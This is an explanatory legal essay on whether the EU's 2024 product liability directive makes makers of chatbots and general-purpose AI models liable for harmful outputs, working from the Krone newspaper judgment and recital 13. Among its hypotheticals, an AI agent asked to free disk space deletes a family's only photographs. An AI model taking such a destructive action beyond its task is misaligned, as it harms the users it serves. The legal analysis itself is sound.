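# How the EU's reformed product liability law treats harmful outputs of general-purpose AI models

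## European product liability from 1985 to 2022

Product liability law governs when the maker of a product must pay for harm the product causes. In the European Union, its main source for four decades has been the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (the 1985 Directive). Its successor, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the 2024 Directive), covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 Directive. The change matters to companies whose AI models answer people's questions, because a wrong answer about a medicine or a gas boiler can injure the person who follows it. Lawyers disagree about whether the 2024 Directive covers such an answer, and much of the disagreement stems from a 2021 judgment about a health column in an Austrian newspaper.

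### Terms from AI law and EU law

The AI terms come from the EU's AI Act of 2024, a separate law on AI safety. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. An AI system is the working software around a model, such as a chatbot. A provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name.

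A pharmacy chain might, for example, offer a website chatbot that runs on an AI laboratory's model. The chain pays the laboratory for access and adds its own instructions and logo. The laboratory is the provider of the general-purpose AI model, and the chain is the provider of the AI system. If a parent asks the chatbot how much cough syrup to give a child, the answer is the output. The laboratory's model generates that answer, and the chain's chatbot displays it to the parent, who may never have heard of the laboratory.

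The AI Act is a regulation, while both product liability laws are directives. A regulation binds people and companies directly in every member state, whereas a directive requires the states to pass national laws that put it into effect, or "transpose" it. Austria transposed the 1985 Directive through its Product Liability Act, first passed in 1988, so an injured Austrian sues under that act in an Austrian court. If the directive's meaning is in doubt, the court can refer a question to the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg. The Court of Justice interprets the directive and leaves the dispute to the national court, but its interpretation also binds other courts that face the same issue.

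EU laws open with recitals, paragraphs in which the legislators give their reasons, followed by articles, which contain the rules. Recitals have no binding force. Judges use them to interpret unclear articles but may not rely on one to depart from an article's wording, as the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* in 1998. A limit that appears only in a recital is therefore open to challenge. *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (Wagner, 2022) raised this doubt about the first draft of the new product liability law, in which the Commission had mentioned an exemption for open-source software (programs whose code anyone may use and change) only in the recitals. Wagner asked for an express exception in an article. The legislators later added one, but they left their statement that information is not a product in a recital.

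### Liability without fault

Before 1985, a person hurt by a product generally had to sue in contract or in negligence. Suppose a kettle's handle comes off and the boiling water scalds the buyer's daughter. The buyer can sue the shop under their contract, but the daughter usually has no contract with anyone, and neither of them has one with the factory. The daughter can sue the factory in negligence, but she must prove fault, meaning that the maker took less care than it should have, and most of the evidence is inside the factory. The European Commission observed in its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) that fault became very hard for claimants to prove as production grew more complex during the twentieth century.

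Liability without fault, also called strict liability, removes that step. If the kettle was defective and the defect caused the burn, the maker pays, even if the maker was not careless.

Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, traced the idea to Roger Traynor, a judge on California's Supreme Court. In *Escola v Coca Cola Bottling Company*, a 1944 case about an exploding bottle, Traynor argued that an accident weighs heavily on one consumer, whereas the manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost over all its customers through the price. He made this argument in a separate opinion, but almost twenty years later he wrote the majority opinion in a similar case. Hans-Claudius Taschner, the Commission official in charge of the European draft, adopted the reasoning and fought for a recital that called liability without fault "the sole means" of sharing the risks of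 modern production fairly.

Article 4 of the 1985 Directive required the claimant to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Each of these terms had a narrower legal meaning than its everyday one.

Damage covered death and personal injury. It also covered harm exceeding 500 ECU (the euro's forerunner) to property of a kind ordinarily used in private life, if the victim mainly used it that way. Damage to an office desk did not count, nor did damage to the defective product itself. National law governed compensation for pain and suffering.

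A product was defective if it did "not provide the safety which a person is entitled to expect". The court had to consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation (such as its instructions and warnings), its reasonably expected use, and when the maker put it into circulation. To prove the causal link, the daughter in the example would have to show that the water spilled because the handle was loose, not because she dropped the kettle, but she would not have to show what went wrong at the factory.

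Any injured person, including a bystander, could claim under the 1985 Directive. Claimants had three years from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity, and the right lapsed ten years after the producer put the item into circulation. A producer could not use a contract to avoid this liability. The Directive also left existing contract and fault claims intact, so a victim who failed under it could still bring those claims.

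### A compromise with negligence

The Commission published its first draft in 1976 and a revised one in 1979, but the Council did not adopt the law until July 1985. The main dispute was over whether liability should be strict. Industry warned that strict liability would bring a flood of claims. According to Wagner, it eventually accepted the label in return for a series of concessions. Some of these limited the money at stake, such as the 500 ECU threshold and an option for member states to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items at no less than 70 million ECU. Others brought back something close to a test of fault.

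Under the 1985 directive, courts judged whether a product was defective by the safety people could expect when the maker put it into circulation. A product did not become defective merely because a better one came out later. The level of safety people may expect is hard to determine. Wagner points out that a survey would not help, since most people simply expect "safety" and have never thought about its exact level or its price. In Wagner's view, a court ends up comparing the cost of a safer design with the harm it would have prevented. Judges make much the same comparison when they decide whether a designer was careless.

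Under the development risk defence, a producer escaped liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge when the producer put the product into circulation did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A drug company could use the defence for a side effect that no test of the day would have revealed. Member states could exclude the defence from their own laws.

Taschner never accepted that any of this diluted the principle, and for some accidents he had a point. A bottle that leaves a well-run plant with a crack is defective however carefully the staff inspected the line, but the bottler might well defeat a negligence claim. The two kinds of claim are much more alike when the alleged defect is in a design that every copy shares. Most software flaws are design flaws, because copying a program does not usually introduce new ones. Software makers therefore had more to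 gain from the compromise than bottlers did, if the 1985 Directive applied to software at all.

### Whether software was a product

In 1985 the Council defined a product as "all movables", which roughly means things other than land and buildings. The definition included electricity but did not mention software. It excluded farm produce and game until legislators removed that exception in 1999.

The directive's German and English texts differ. The German text has *bewegliche Sache*, a movable thing, and under the German Civil Code a thing is a corporeal object. On that reading, a program can never be a product. The English "movable" leaves more room to include software. The directive's mention of electricity, which is also intangible, supported both sides, as Wagner explains. One side could argue that other intangible goods may count by analogy, and the other that the Council had to name electricity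 specially, so the intangible goods it did not name are excluded. Linklaters' *Liability for Software under the current Product Liability Directive* sets out a historical argument for inclusion, which is that the directive's silence on software proves little because no other intangible product was made industrially and sold to large numbers of end users in the 1980s. It adds the practical objection that the directive "is what it is".

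Some lawyers argued that when a dangerous program is sold on a disc, the disc is a defective movable and its producer is liable. This argument doesn't cover most software today, which is delivered over a network. It also makes liability for the same bug depend on how the program was delivered, which is hard to justify.

Liability for software built into a machine was less disputed. Wagner reports widespread agreement that the maker of a car or a telephone is liable for defective programs inside it, because they make the hardware, which is undoubtedly a product, defective too. Mantrov (2023), in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered by the Product Liability*, disagreed, arguing that if a faulty program caused a home heater to start a fire, neither the heater's maker nor the program's developer would be liable under the 1985 Directive. Wagner's reading of the maker's liability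 is more convincing, because a heater that sets fire to the house lacks the safety people may expect, whether the fault is in its wiring or its software.

The directive also distinguished products from services. In *Veedfald* (2001), a hospital had made a defective fluid for flushing a donor kidney, and the Court of Justice applied the directive even though the fluid was used in medical treatment. A decade later, the Court considered the case of a boy burned during surgery by a heated mattress with faulty temperature control. The hospital had bought the mattress from a supplier, so it was only a service provider and the directive did not apply to it, according to *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021), a note by the London barristers' chambers 2TG. The maker of a defective product could be liable when someone used it in a service, but the directive did not cover the service itself.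 Neither case settled whether the directive applied when a product was physically sound but the words printed on it caused harm.

### The Krone judgment

On 31 December 2016, a regional edition of the *Kronen-Zeitung*, an Austrian newspaper, published advice on relieving rheumatic pain. A member of a religious order with expertise in herbal medicine wrote it for the paper's daily advice column. The instructions were to rub fat or oil into the sore area, press freshly grated horseradish onto it and leave it there for two to five hours, but the correct time was two to five minutes. One reader left the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours, until severe pain from a toxic skin reaction made her remove it.

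She sued the publisher, KRONE-Verlag, for her injury and lost at first instance and on appeal. Austria's Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice whether a printed newspaper containing wrong health advice could be a defective product under the 1985 Directive.

*What's the worst that could happen?*, a 2021 post on a consumer law blog, sets out the Opinion of Advocate General Hogan, who advised the judges before they ruled. Hogan thought the newspaper was not a defective product, because the text of the directive was about physical things and physical defects. A newspaper would be defective if a protruding staple or toxic ink injured someone, but here the fault was in the intellectual content. He also feared that making publishers liable without fault for every wrong tip would threaten press freedom.

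The judges agreed on 10 June 2021. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), they began from the definition of defect. Whether a product is defective depends on its inherent characteristics, which relate among other things to its presentation and use. The horseradish advice was a service that the newspaper merely carried, and it concerned neither the newspaper's presentation nor its use. The directive contained no rule on damage from such a service, and the judges considered this omission deliberate. They pointed out that in 1990 the Commission had proposed a separate directive on the liability of service providers, which the EU never adopted.

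The ruling protected the publisher, the printer and the columnist only against liability without fault. The Court of Justice of the European Union expressly left other claims open, such as one based on the publisher's negligence. A reader in the same position would have to show that somebody at the paper was careless, for instance by not questioning a treatment time of several hours.

Few commentators objected to the result. Mantrov defended it as consistent with the word "movables" and with the earlier hospital cases, and noted that it also applies to books and journals, whether or not the publisher had editorial control over the text. Machnikowski (2022), in *Product Liability for Information products?*, agreed with the result but found some of the Court's arguments unconvincing.

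The blog post *What's the worst that could happen?* had already identified a difficulty in the Opinion. Courts consider instructions and warnings when deciding whether a product is safe, yet Hogan's remarks on "mere advice" suggested that a consumer misled by a manual or a label would have to prove negligence. The post notes that Hogan did not address how the two could be reconciled. The judges' narrower wording offers a way to reconcile them, because it excluded advice in a newspaper about "another physical item". If the same mistake had appeared on a jar of grated horseradish, it would have concerned the use of the jar's own contents, and the buyer could have argued that the horseradish was defective because of its presentation.

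The judgment made it harder to bring software under product liability law. Wagner concluded that it ruled out the storage-medium argument, since if false words do not make a newspaper defective, bugs in a program do not make the DVD that stores it defective. Anyone who wanted the law to cover software now had to show that the program itself was a product.

The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) uses two variations on the horseradish case to consider how far *Krone* protects the makers of chatbots. In the first, a social media platform shows a user an old home remedy in which the person who posted it typed "eight hours" instead of "eight minutes". The institute, an independent body of European lawyers, would treat the post like a printed page because the AI system only displayed someone else's content. In the second,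 the platform's AI system generates the recipe itself from a variety of sources, with the same error. The institute would not apply *Krone* to this case, because the injury results from what the system was built to do.

That distinction fits the Court's emphasis on inherent characteristics. A newspaper is the same physical object whatever the column says, whereas a chatbot's answers result directly from how its makers built and trained it. But a defendant can also cite *Krone*, since a chatbot's advice about horseradish concerns another physical item too, and a company could call the chatbot merely the medium of an advisory service. The case concerned a printed newspaper, so the Court did not need to choose between these readings.

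### Makers or operators

While the Austrian case was going through the courts, the EU institutions were arguing about who should pay for harm from AI. On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) called for a regulation that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable. It also called for an exhaustive list of such systems, which the Commission would review at least every six months.

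Parliament distinguished between a frontend operator, who has some control over the risk of running the system and benefits from its operation, and a backend operator, who continuously defines the technology's features and supplies data and essential support. In the pharmacy example, the chain would be the frontend operator, and the laboratory might be a backend operator if it kept the model running and product liability law did not already cover it. Each would owe the victim the full sum, and they could then divide it between themselves according to their degree of control. Strict liability would apply only if such a chatbot was on the high-risk list.

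The members reasoned that an operator controls a risk much as a car's owner does, and is often the first party a victim can identify. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot can read the name on its side but may not know who wrote its software. The members also wanted the 1985 Directive revised, and urged the Commission to clarify whether digital content and digital services were products.

Wagner thought strict liability for operators was a mistake. The user of a self-driving car has no more influence over its driving than a passenger has over a bus, and holding users liable for accidents they could not have prevented by taking more care does little for safety. The manufacturer decides how the car behaves and can keep improving it through updates. Operators would still be liable for their own carelessness. This argument is strong for cars but weaker for a company like the pharmacy chain, which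 keeps a good deal of control over its chatbot by writing its instructions and deciding what customers may ask it. However, a company that sells an AI system under its own name may well count as a manufacturer itself, in which case the choice between the two approaches matters less.

Wagner relates that the Commission's departments for justice and consumers and for the internal market disagreed for some time about which approach to take. They settled on holding makers liable. On 28 September 2022, the Commission proposed replacing the 1985 Directive with a new one that named software alongside electricity as a product. It also proposed a short AI Liability Directive on evidence in fault-based claims, and dropped Parliament's plan for strict operator liability.

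## 2022 to 2024: software becomes a product, information does not

Before settling on the directive's wording, the Commission consulted consumer groups, companies, insurers and academics. According to its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), most wanted EU law to make clear that software is a product, but most industry representatives preferred non-binding guidelines to a change in the law.

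The Commission then compared three ways to cover software under the law. The narrowest covered only programs and digital services that another product needs in order to work, such as the software in a robot vacuum cleaner. The second also covered standalone programs that can cause harm themselves, such as a medical smartphone app. The widest added compensation for violations of fundamental rights, such as discrimination by recruitment software. The Commission chose the second option and left privacy and discrimination to other laws. This option also let victims sue a wider group of companies, and the Commission expected it to raise compensation by between €0.15 million and €22.13 million a year. Even the higher figure is small for the whole EU, so the Commission evidently did not expect a large increase in claims.

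The Commission also confirmed that AI systems are products. An injured person could claim against the provider of a defective AI system or against a manufacturer that built the system into another product. The only thing the draft excluded as information was source code, the text that programmers write, which the Commission called "pure information".

### How the exclusion grew

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two months after the Commission published its proposal. Over the following year, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each prepared their own version of the text.

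Parliament did not adopt either of two members' proposals to change the law's scope considerably. In May 2023 Eugen Jurzyca proposed excluding standalone software and "new innovative software" so as not to hamper innovation, which would probably have kept most chatbots out of the law (Parltrack, *Activities of Eugen Jurzyca related to 2022/0302(COD)*). Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques proposed extending the law to digital content that a product needs in order to work, including the traffic data in a navigation system as well as the service that delivers it (Parltrack, *Activities of Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques related to 2022/0302(COD)*).

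Industry put up some resistance to including standalone software, although Wagner found it a mystery that industry let the reform through with no apparent resistance. After two parliamentary committees voted on the text on 9 October 2023, DOT Europe (2023), which represents internet companies, said that industry still had reservations about including such software.

In a table dated 18 October 2023, the European Parliament (2023) compared the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's versions for the next round of negotiations. The three largely agreed on software. The Commission had covered programs stored on a device or accessed through the cloud, and Parliament and the Council both added software-as-a-service, where customers use a program that runs on the supplier's computers. All three listed AI systems as examples of software and treated providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

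Parliament kept the Commission's narrow exclusion of source code, but the Council replaced it with a general rule that information is not a product. The Council added that product liability should not apply to the content of digital files, such as media files, e-books or "the mere source code of software". The final recital 13 uses almost the same wording.

The Council gave no reason for the change in the table. The most likely explanation is the *Krone* judgment on newspaper advice, because an e-book is a close digital equivalent of a printed page. Wagner also traces the exclusion to *Krone*.

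Two other differences matter for AI. Parliament wanted courts to consider a software producer's original intent when someone put ordinarily harmless software into a product with higher safety expectations. Suppliers of general-purpose models could have relied on this wording, because other businesses build products on their models that the suppliers never planned. The final recital 13 omits it. Parliament also moved the exemption for non-commercial open-source software into Article 2. None of the three institutions proposed moving the exclusion of information there.

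The negotiations continued for more than a year after ChatGPT's release, but the recitals and definitions on software in the three versions and the final text do not mention chatbots, generative AI or general-purpose models. The closest phrase is in a recital on medical devices that Parliament proposed, under which software "intended for general purposes" would not have counted as a medical device, even in a healthcare setting. The drafts therefore contain no direct evidence of whether anyone was thinking of a chatbot's answers when the Council excluded information.

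Negotiators reached a political agreement on 14 December 2023, as Agence Europe reported in *Product liability, MEPs give green light to European Parliament/EU Council agreement* (2024). Parliament approved the text on 12 March 2024 by 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). The final directive is dated 23 October 2024.

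### What the final text covers

Article 4(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) keeps the phrase "all movables" from the 1985 Directive. Electricity was the only intangible product the 1985 Directive named. The new Directive adds software and digital manufacturing files, and it also names raw materials. Article 4 does not define software.

Recital 13 gives operating systems, firmware (the built-in programs that run a device), computer programs, applications and AI systems as examples of software. A program counts as a product whether the customer installs it, reaches it over a network or subscribes to it as a service. Wagner adds that a program can count even if it never leaves its maker's computers and only processes what users send to it. A program that a developer writes for a single customer also counts. A chatbot on a pharmacy chain's website is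 therefore a product, and the dispute is about its answers.

The same recital later excludes information, including source code. Every program comes from source code, so a court that took this literally could exclude all software. Wagner concludes that the exclusion cannot apply when a company distributes working software to the public. Wagner thinks the exclusion is best understood by returning to the Commission's phrase "pure information", so that the "content of digital files" refers to the meaning of what is stored in them. A recipe in an e-book would be content in this sense, but the program that displays the e-book would not.

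Under Recital 16, digital files as such are not products, but digital manufacturing files are. Article 4(2) defines a digital manufacturing file as a digital version of an object, or a template for it, with the "functional information" that a machine or tool needs to make the object automatically. The Commission's original definition ended at "digital template of a movable". Parliament and the Council both added the requirement about controlling machinery, which the Commission had mentioned only in a recital. The Council also added the example of a faulty computer-aided design file for a 3D-printed object that hurts someone.

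Under Recital 17, the directive does not apply to services as such, but it does apply to a "related service", which Article 4(3) defines as a digital service so closely connected to a product that the product could not perform one or more of its functions without it. If the manufacturer controls the connection, the service counts as a component of the product. The recital's examples are a continuous feed of traffic data to a navigation system, a service that tracks health data through a device's sensors, temperature control for a smart fridge, and a voice assistant that operates other products. Internet access is not a related service, because the manufacturer does not control it.

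Whether an error counts as information or as a product defect can therefore depend on how it reaches the user. If a newspaper wrongly reports that a mountain road is open, the report is information, and a driver who relies on it has no product liability claim. If the same error reaches the driver through a live feed that the car's navigation system needs, it may be a defect in the car. Wagner (2025), in *EU-Produkthaftung 2.0*, concludes that a supplier of corrupted data will now be liable as a service provider under the directive. Liability is less clear when a company supplies a database once, with no continuing service. Leitão-Marques's amendment on content might have settled this.

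### Treating an answer as information

The simplest argument for excluding a chatbot's answers is that they are information in the ordinary sense. A user asks which mushrooms are safe to eat, reads the reply and decides what to do. The reader of the *Kronen-Zeitung* was in much the same position when she followed its horseradish advice.

Wagner supports this view with the examples of an e-book that repeats the horseradish advice and a smartphone app that gives wrong advice about edible mushrooms. Wagner would exclude both from product liability. The app is the more revealing example because Wagner has no doubt that apps are software and that software is a product. If the app's advice still falls outside the directive, proving that a program displayed dangerous words is not enough to establish liability.

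However, the example may not extend to generative AI. Wagner's footnote cites *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a 1991 American case about a mushroom encyclopaedia, and an app that reproduces such a book is just a book on a screen. Wagner does not specify whether the imaginary app displays prewritten text or generates its own. The German article of 2025 repeats the example, but it also describes the reform's consequences for large language models such as ChatGPT as far-reaching. That remark concerns services connected to software and does not settle the legal status of a model's answer. Still, such far-reaching consequences would be surprising if the directive did not cover the models' main output.

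There are good policy reasons for the exclusion. It would treat a chatbot and a newspaper alike when they give the same advice. It would also spare courts from deciding, under a law designed for defective physical goods, whether a text about diet or medicine is safe enough. Victims could still sue for negligence if they could prove that a company was careless.

The wording helps defendants less than it first seems to. Its examples, media files and e-books, have fixed content, usually written or recorded by people, which a device then reproduces, whereas a chatbot's answer is generated by software in response to a question. A court could extend the exclusion to such answers, but the examples do not require it to.

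### Treating an answer as evidence of defective software

A claimant can also accept that information is not a product and sue over the software instead, arguing that the chatbot is the product and its dangerous answer is evidence of a defect. Similarly, if a fever thermometer reads two degrees too low, it can harm a child only through the number a parent sees, yet the natural complaint is that the thermometer is defective.

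The European Law Institute takes this approach to a home remedy that an AI system generates itself. Clemens Danda, a researcher at the German Aerospace Center's Institute for AI Safety, argues for it more tentatively in the opening chapter of *Neue europäische Produkthaftung*, a collection edited by Ebers, Gsell and colleagues (2025). Danda questions whether a court can exclude human-readable text as information without also considering the defective AI behind it. He finds it strange that strictly applying *Krone* to software would separate a harmful output from the faulty program that produced it. Danda adds that Tomàs Gabriel García-Micó, who contributed a chapter on Spanish law, takes a similar view.

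Danda also argues that including software and AI would have no real effect if the decision did not extend to their output. This goes too far as a general claim, because the decision would still matter for software that brakes a car or controls an insulin pump, even if chatbots' answers were excluded. The argument is stronger for products that only answer questions. If no answer can show that such a product is unsafe, the directive nominally covers the product but leaves almost no grounds for suing.

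The drafting history offers some support. When the Commission chose to cover standalone software, its example was a medical app. Some medical apps operate equipment, but many can injure a patient only by showing somebody a wrong result. For example, an app that miscalculates an insulin dose can cause harm if a person injects the amount shown. The Commission can hardly have meant to include such apps while excluding the only way they cause harm. A defendant would reply that the Council added its broader exclusion later, and that the final text prevails over the Commission's plans.

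Recital 17 is harder for a defendant to rebut. Its examples of services that can determine a product's safety include traffic data for navigation systems and health tracking. Drivers read or hear the directions that a navigation system derives from the data, and people read the heart rate or step count that a health tracker reports. Information can therefore make a product defective even if a person has to act on it before any harm occurs.

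*Krone* remains the main obstacle. The newspaper was a product too, and the judges refused to treat the wrong treatment time as evidence that it was defective. The claimant's best answer is that a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, produces the mistake itself. This difference is clear when a chatbot invents a remedy, but less clear when it accurately summarises a web page containing a misprint, because the system has then worked as its maker intended. A court could still ask whether a safe chatbot would have detected that two hours of horseradish is too long.

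Under this argument, the exclusion of information would still protect software that accurately delivers somebody else's words. A company that sells an e-book reader or video player would not be liable for false statements or bad medical advice in a book or film that its software displayed correctly. Lawmakers who had the *Krone* newspaper in mind may have wanted the exclusion to do no more than this.

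The exclusion appears in a recital, which judges may not use to depart from an article. Article 4(1) includes software in the definition of "product" without any exception for the information it provides. A claimant can therefore reasonably argue that recital 13 cannot remove a chatbot's most important function from that definition. A defendant can reasonably reply that the recital only interprets the word "product", which the article leaves open, and that recitals are meant to interpret unclear words. If a court accepts the defendant's argument, it must still decide how much the word "information" covers.

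### Read by a person or executed by software

Another way to distinguish information from products is by how the output is used. If a person reads it and decides what to do, it is information and falls outside the directive, but if software carries it out, the directive applies. This approach has a basis in recital 16, which counts a design file as a product because a machine can use it, but does not count a photograph of the same object.

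Danda's chapter in Ebers and colleagues explains that the traditional exclusion of information concerns content people create for other people, who keep control over how they use it. That reasoning does not apply when one machine processes another's output and nobody can notice a mistake. Danda would extend this argument to data used to train or run an AI model, because nobody consumes such data as a reader would.

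Danda proposes that courts look beyond execution and also consider whether the output has a purely technical use, whether a machine generated it without human contribution, and whether a person has real influence over how it is used. The result is mixed for a chatbot's answer to a hiker, because a machine generated the answer, which favours liability, but the hiker decides whether to eat the mushroom. Danda finds the case for liability most convincing in safety-critical uses and where human supervision is minimal. Danda also warns that people who come to trust generated information may stop checking it, which would leave them with little real control over how it is used.

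The distinction between reading and execution has two weaknesses as a strict rule. It doesn't fit the navigation and health-tracking examples in recital 17, where a person often reads the result. It can also make liability depend on how the output reaches a device. Suppose an AI system recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug. The directive applies if the system sends the figure to an infusion pump, but not if a nurse types it in.

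Language models make it harder to separate software from information, because they use ordinary language both to control machines and to inform people. Danda gives the example of a robot whose language model plans its movements and talks to people nearby. The sentence "the path is clear" could be an instruction to the robot's motors, reassurance to a pedestrian, or both.

### Four outputs compared

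The choice between these approaches matters less often than one might expect from the dispute. The table applies each approach to four outputs. "Covered" means only that the directive can apply; the injured person must still prove a defect and the other elements of a claim.

| Output | If an answer is information | If an answer can show that software is defective | If software must execute the output |
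|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot calls a poisonous mushroom edible | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| An agent deletes family photos | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A model steers a home device | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A model generates a file for a 3D printer | Covered, as a manufacturing file | Covered | Covered |

In the mushroom example, a hiker photographs a death cap, a chatbot identifies it as an edible species, and the hiker eats it and needs a liver transplant. Whether the hiker has a product liability claim depends entirely on the approach the court takes. The thermometer comparison is strongest for an app that only identifies mushrooms from photographs, since such an app is a kind of measuring instrument. A general chatbot that answers a question about mushrooms in passing looks more like a reference book, although it is also software.

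The case of the deleted photos is easier. A user asks an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by operating other software, to free up disk space, and it erases the only copy of the family's photographs. The directive treats the destruction of private data as damage, and the loss results from what the software did. A company might argue that the model produced only a line of text, the deletion command, which another program executed. That argument should fail even if a model's answers count as information, because recital 13 expressly recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution".

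The photo case becomes difficult again if the chatbot has no access to the computer and instead gives the user a command that deletes the photos when the user runs it. The user has no claim under the directive if answers are information, but the claim can proceed if a dangerous answer can show that the chatbot is defective. The execution test gives no clear result, because the computer executes the command but the user chooses to run it without understanding it.

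Suppose a tenant asks a voice assistant to turn the heating down slightly, but the model behind it switches the heating off during a frost, and the tenant develops hypothermia. Recital 17 lists voice assistants that control other products as related services, so the assistant can be a component of the heating system. If the heating manufacturer had no part in connecting the assistant, it is still software and can be a product in its own right.

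The assistant might also cause harm by telling the tenant that the oven is off when it is on. This is information given to a person, but it is about the device that the assistant controls. *Krone* concerned advice about "another physical item", so even a court that excludes most answers could treat this one differently.

EU legislators chose to treat 3D-printing files as products. For example, someone asks a model to design a bookshelf bracket and prints it, but the bracket is too thin and the shelf falls on a child. The design file should count as a product even though another program usually has to convert it into printer movements, because recital 16 gives a computer-aided design file as its example. The file must come from a commercial activity, a condition that a company offering a design service would normally meet. The AI system that generated the file may be a second product.

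If the model had instead written instructions for cutting the bracket from wood, with the same wrong thickness, there would be no manufacturing file. The parents would have to argue that the instructions show the AI system is defective. It is hard to see why a child's claim should depend on whether a printer or a parent made the bracket, which is a reason not to exclude every text that a person reads.

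The argument from defective software is better supported overall. It fits the definition in Article 4(1) and the examples in recital 17, and it still gives the exclusion of information a sensible purpose. But recital 13 is broad enough for a national court to decide the other way, and only the Court of Justice can settle its meaning for the whole EU.

### The status of a general-purpose model

A chatbot's answer often depends on two companies, such as the pharmacy chain and the AI laboratory whose model it uses. Recital 13 names only the providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It doesn't mention the providers of models, even though the legislators cite the AI Act in the same sentence and that act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other elements, such as a user interface.

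A laboratory that sells access to a bare model would not have a strong argument that the recital omits model makers deliberately. The recital covers any "developer or producer of software" and mentions AI system providers only as an example. All three negotiating versions used that example, starting with the one the Commission wrote before ChatGPT existed, so it probably reflects an early draft rather than a later decision to exempt model makers.

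The directive covers a language model as software when a laboratory runs it on its own computers and sells access, because the laboratory is supplying a working program. That program consists largely of weights, the numbers adjusted during training, together with code that uses them to turn a question into an answer. The argument is less straightforward if a company publishes only a file of weights. Although a defendant could call the weights the content of a digital file, they are much closer to the functional information in a manufacturing file than to the text of an e-book, because nobody reads them for their meaning and their only use is to make a computer produce outputs.

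The pharmacy chain's chatbot is itself a product, and the model inside it is most naturally a component. Article 4(4) defines a component as any tangible or intangible item, raw material or related service that is built into a product or connected to it. The Commission's draft had included only items that the product's manufacturer integrated or whose integration it controlled. The final definition drops this condition, although control still matters in the rules on who must pay. A model can therefore be a component whether the chain has downloaded it or connects to it over the internet.

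If the model stays on the laboratory's computers, it may also be a related service. Each time a parent asks about cough syrup, the chatbot sends the question to the laboratory and displays the reply. The chatbot could not answer without the laboratory's service, so the service meets the test in Article 4(3). Wagner reads recital 17 as also requiring the service to affect the product's safety, not merely its performance. A model that suggests doses of medicine would meet this requirement, but one that only makes the chatbot's greetings friendlier would not.

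In 2024, Wagner noted that a service might count as related to a product even when the product is only software, and wrote that it would be interesting to see how far this possibility would go. In an article the following year, Wagner stated more firmly that services connected only to software are covered because standalone software is a product, and mentioned ChatGPT and the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models at that point.

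The choice between these labels seldom matters to the injured person, since a related service is by definition a component. A laboratory gains little by arguing that it sells a service rather than a program, because recital 17's exclusion of services does not extend to related services, and recital 13 covers software supplied as a service. The labels matter even less when a person uses the laboratory's own chatbot, because one company then provides both the model and the system.

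The chain of components may extend back from the model to its training data. Danda suggests that raw data could count as a raw material and a prepared dataset as a component or a product. A company that sold a laboratory mislabelled mushroom photographs might then face a claim from a poisoned hiker. But the directive does not classify training data, and the hiker would have to show that those photographs, among all the training data, made the chatbot defective.

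The dispute over information affects the laboratory as well as the pharmacy chain, because the maker of a component is liable only if the component made the finished product defective. If a court decides that the chatbot's wrong advice on a dose of cough syrup is mere information, that advice does not make the chatbot defective, and the parent cannot recover from the laboratory under the directive by arguing that the model is a component. This obstacle does not arise when an agent deletes files or a model switches off the heating.

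## The 2024 test of defect and the harms it covers

Even if a court accepts that a chatbot's answer can be evidence of defective software, the injured person must still prove that the software is defective under Article 7 of the 2024 Directive and that the injury or loss is of a type listed in Article 6.

Article 7(1) keeps the 1985 test, the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and adds the safety that EU or national law requires. Wagner doubts that the addition changes anything, since courts already took safety rules into account. Under Recital 30, the standard is the safety the public at large is entitled to expect, whatever the victim personally hoped or suspected. The European Law Institute points out that the test concerns safety, not usefulness. A chatbot that gets the date of a battle wrong is faulty, but the error endangers nobody's health, property or data.

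### The factors in Article 7

Article 7(2) tells courts to consider all the circumstances and names nine groups of them. No single one decides the case.

A product's presentation includes its labelling, design and instructions. Article 7 does not mention advertising, but a court could hardly ignore it. If the pharmacy chain calls its chatbot "your pharmacist at home", the public can expect more care over doses than from a chatbot that writes birthday poems. A company might try to lower expectations by saying in its terms that the chatbot is for entertainment only. Danda, in a chapter in Ebers and colleagues, warns that makers may use narrow statements of purpose to limit their liability, as some other EU laws allow. The EU's rules on digital identification, for instance, protect a provider that clearly tells users about limits on use. Danda sees a conflict with Article 7(2), which also requires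 courts to consider reasonably foreseeable use.

Recital 46 explains that phrase in discussing proof, and courts will probably read it the same way here. It covers the use the manufacturer describes, the ordinary use that follows from the product's design, and any use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Recital 31 adds misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. A general chatbot accepts almost any question, so its maker can foresee that people will ask about symptoms and medicines, whatever its terms of use. The European Law Institute also cites a principle from an earlier study of software liability, under which people's foreseeable reactions to software, including their tendency to trust automated output, are part of how it operates. On that view, a maker cannot defend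 itself simply by saying that the user should have checked the output.

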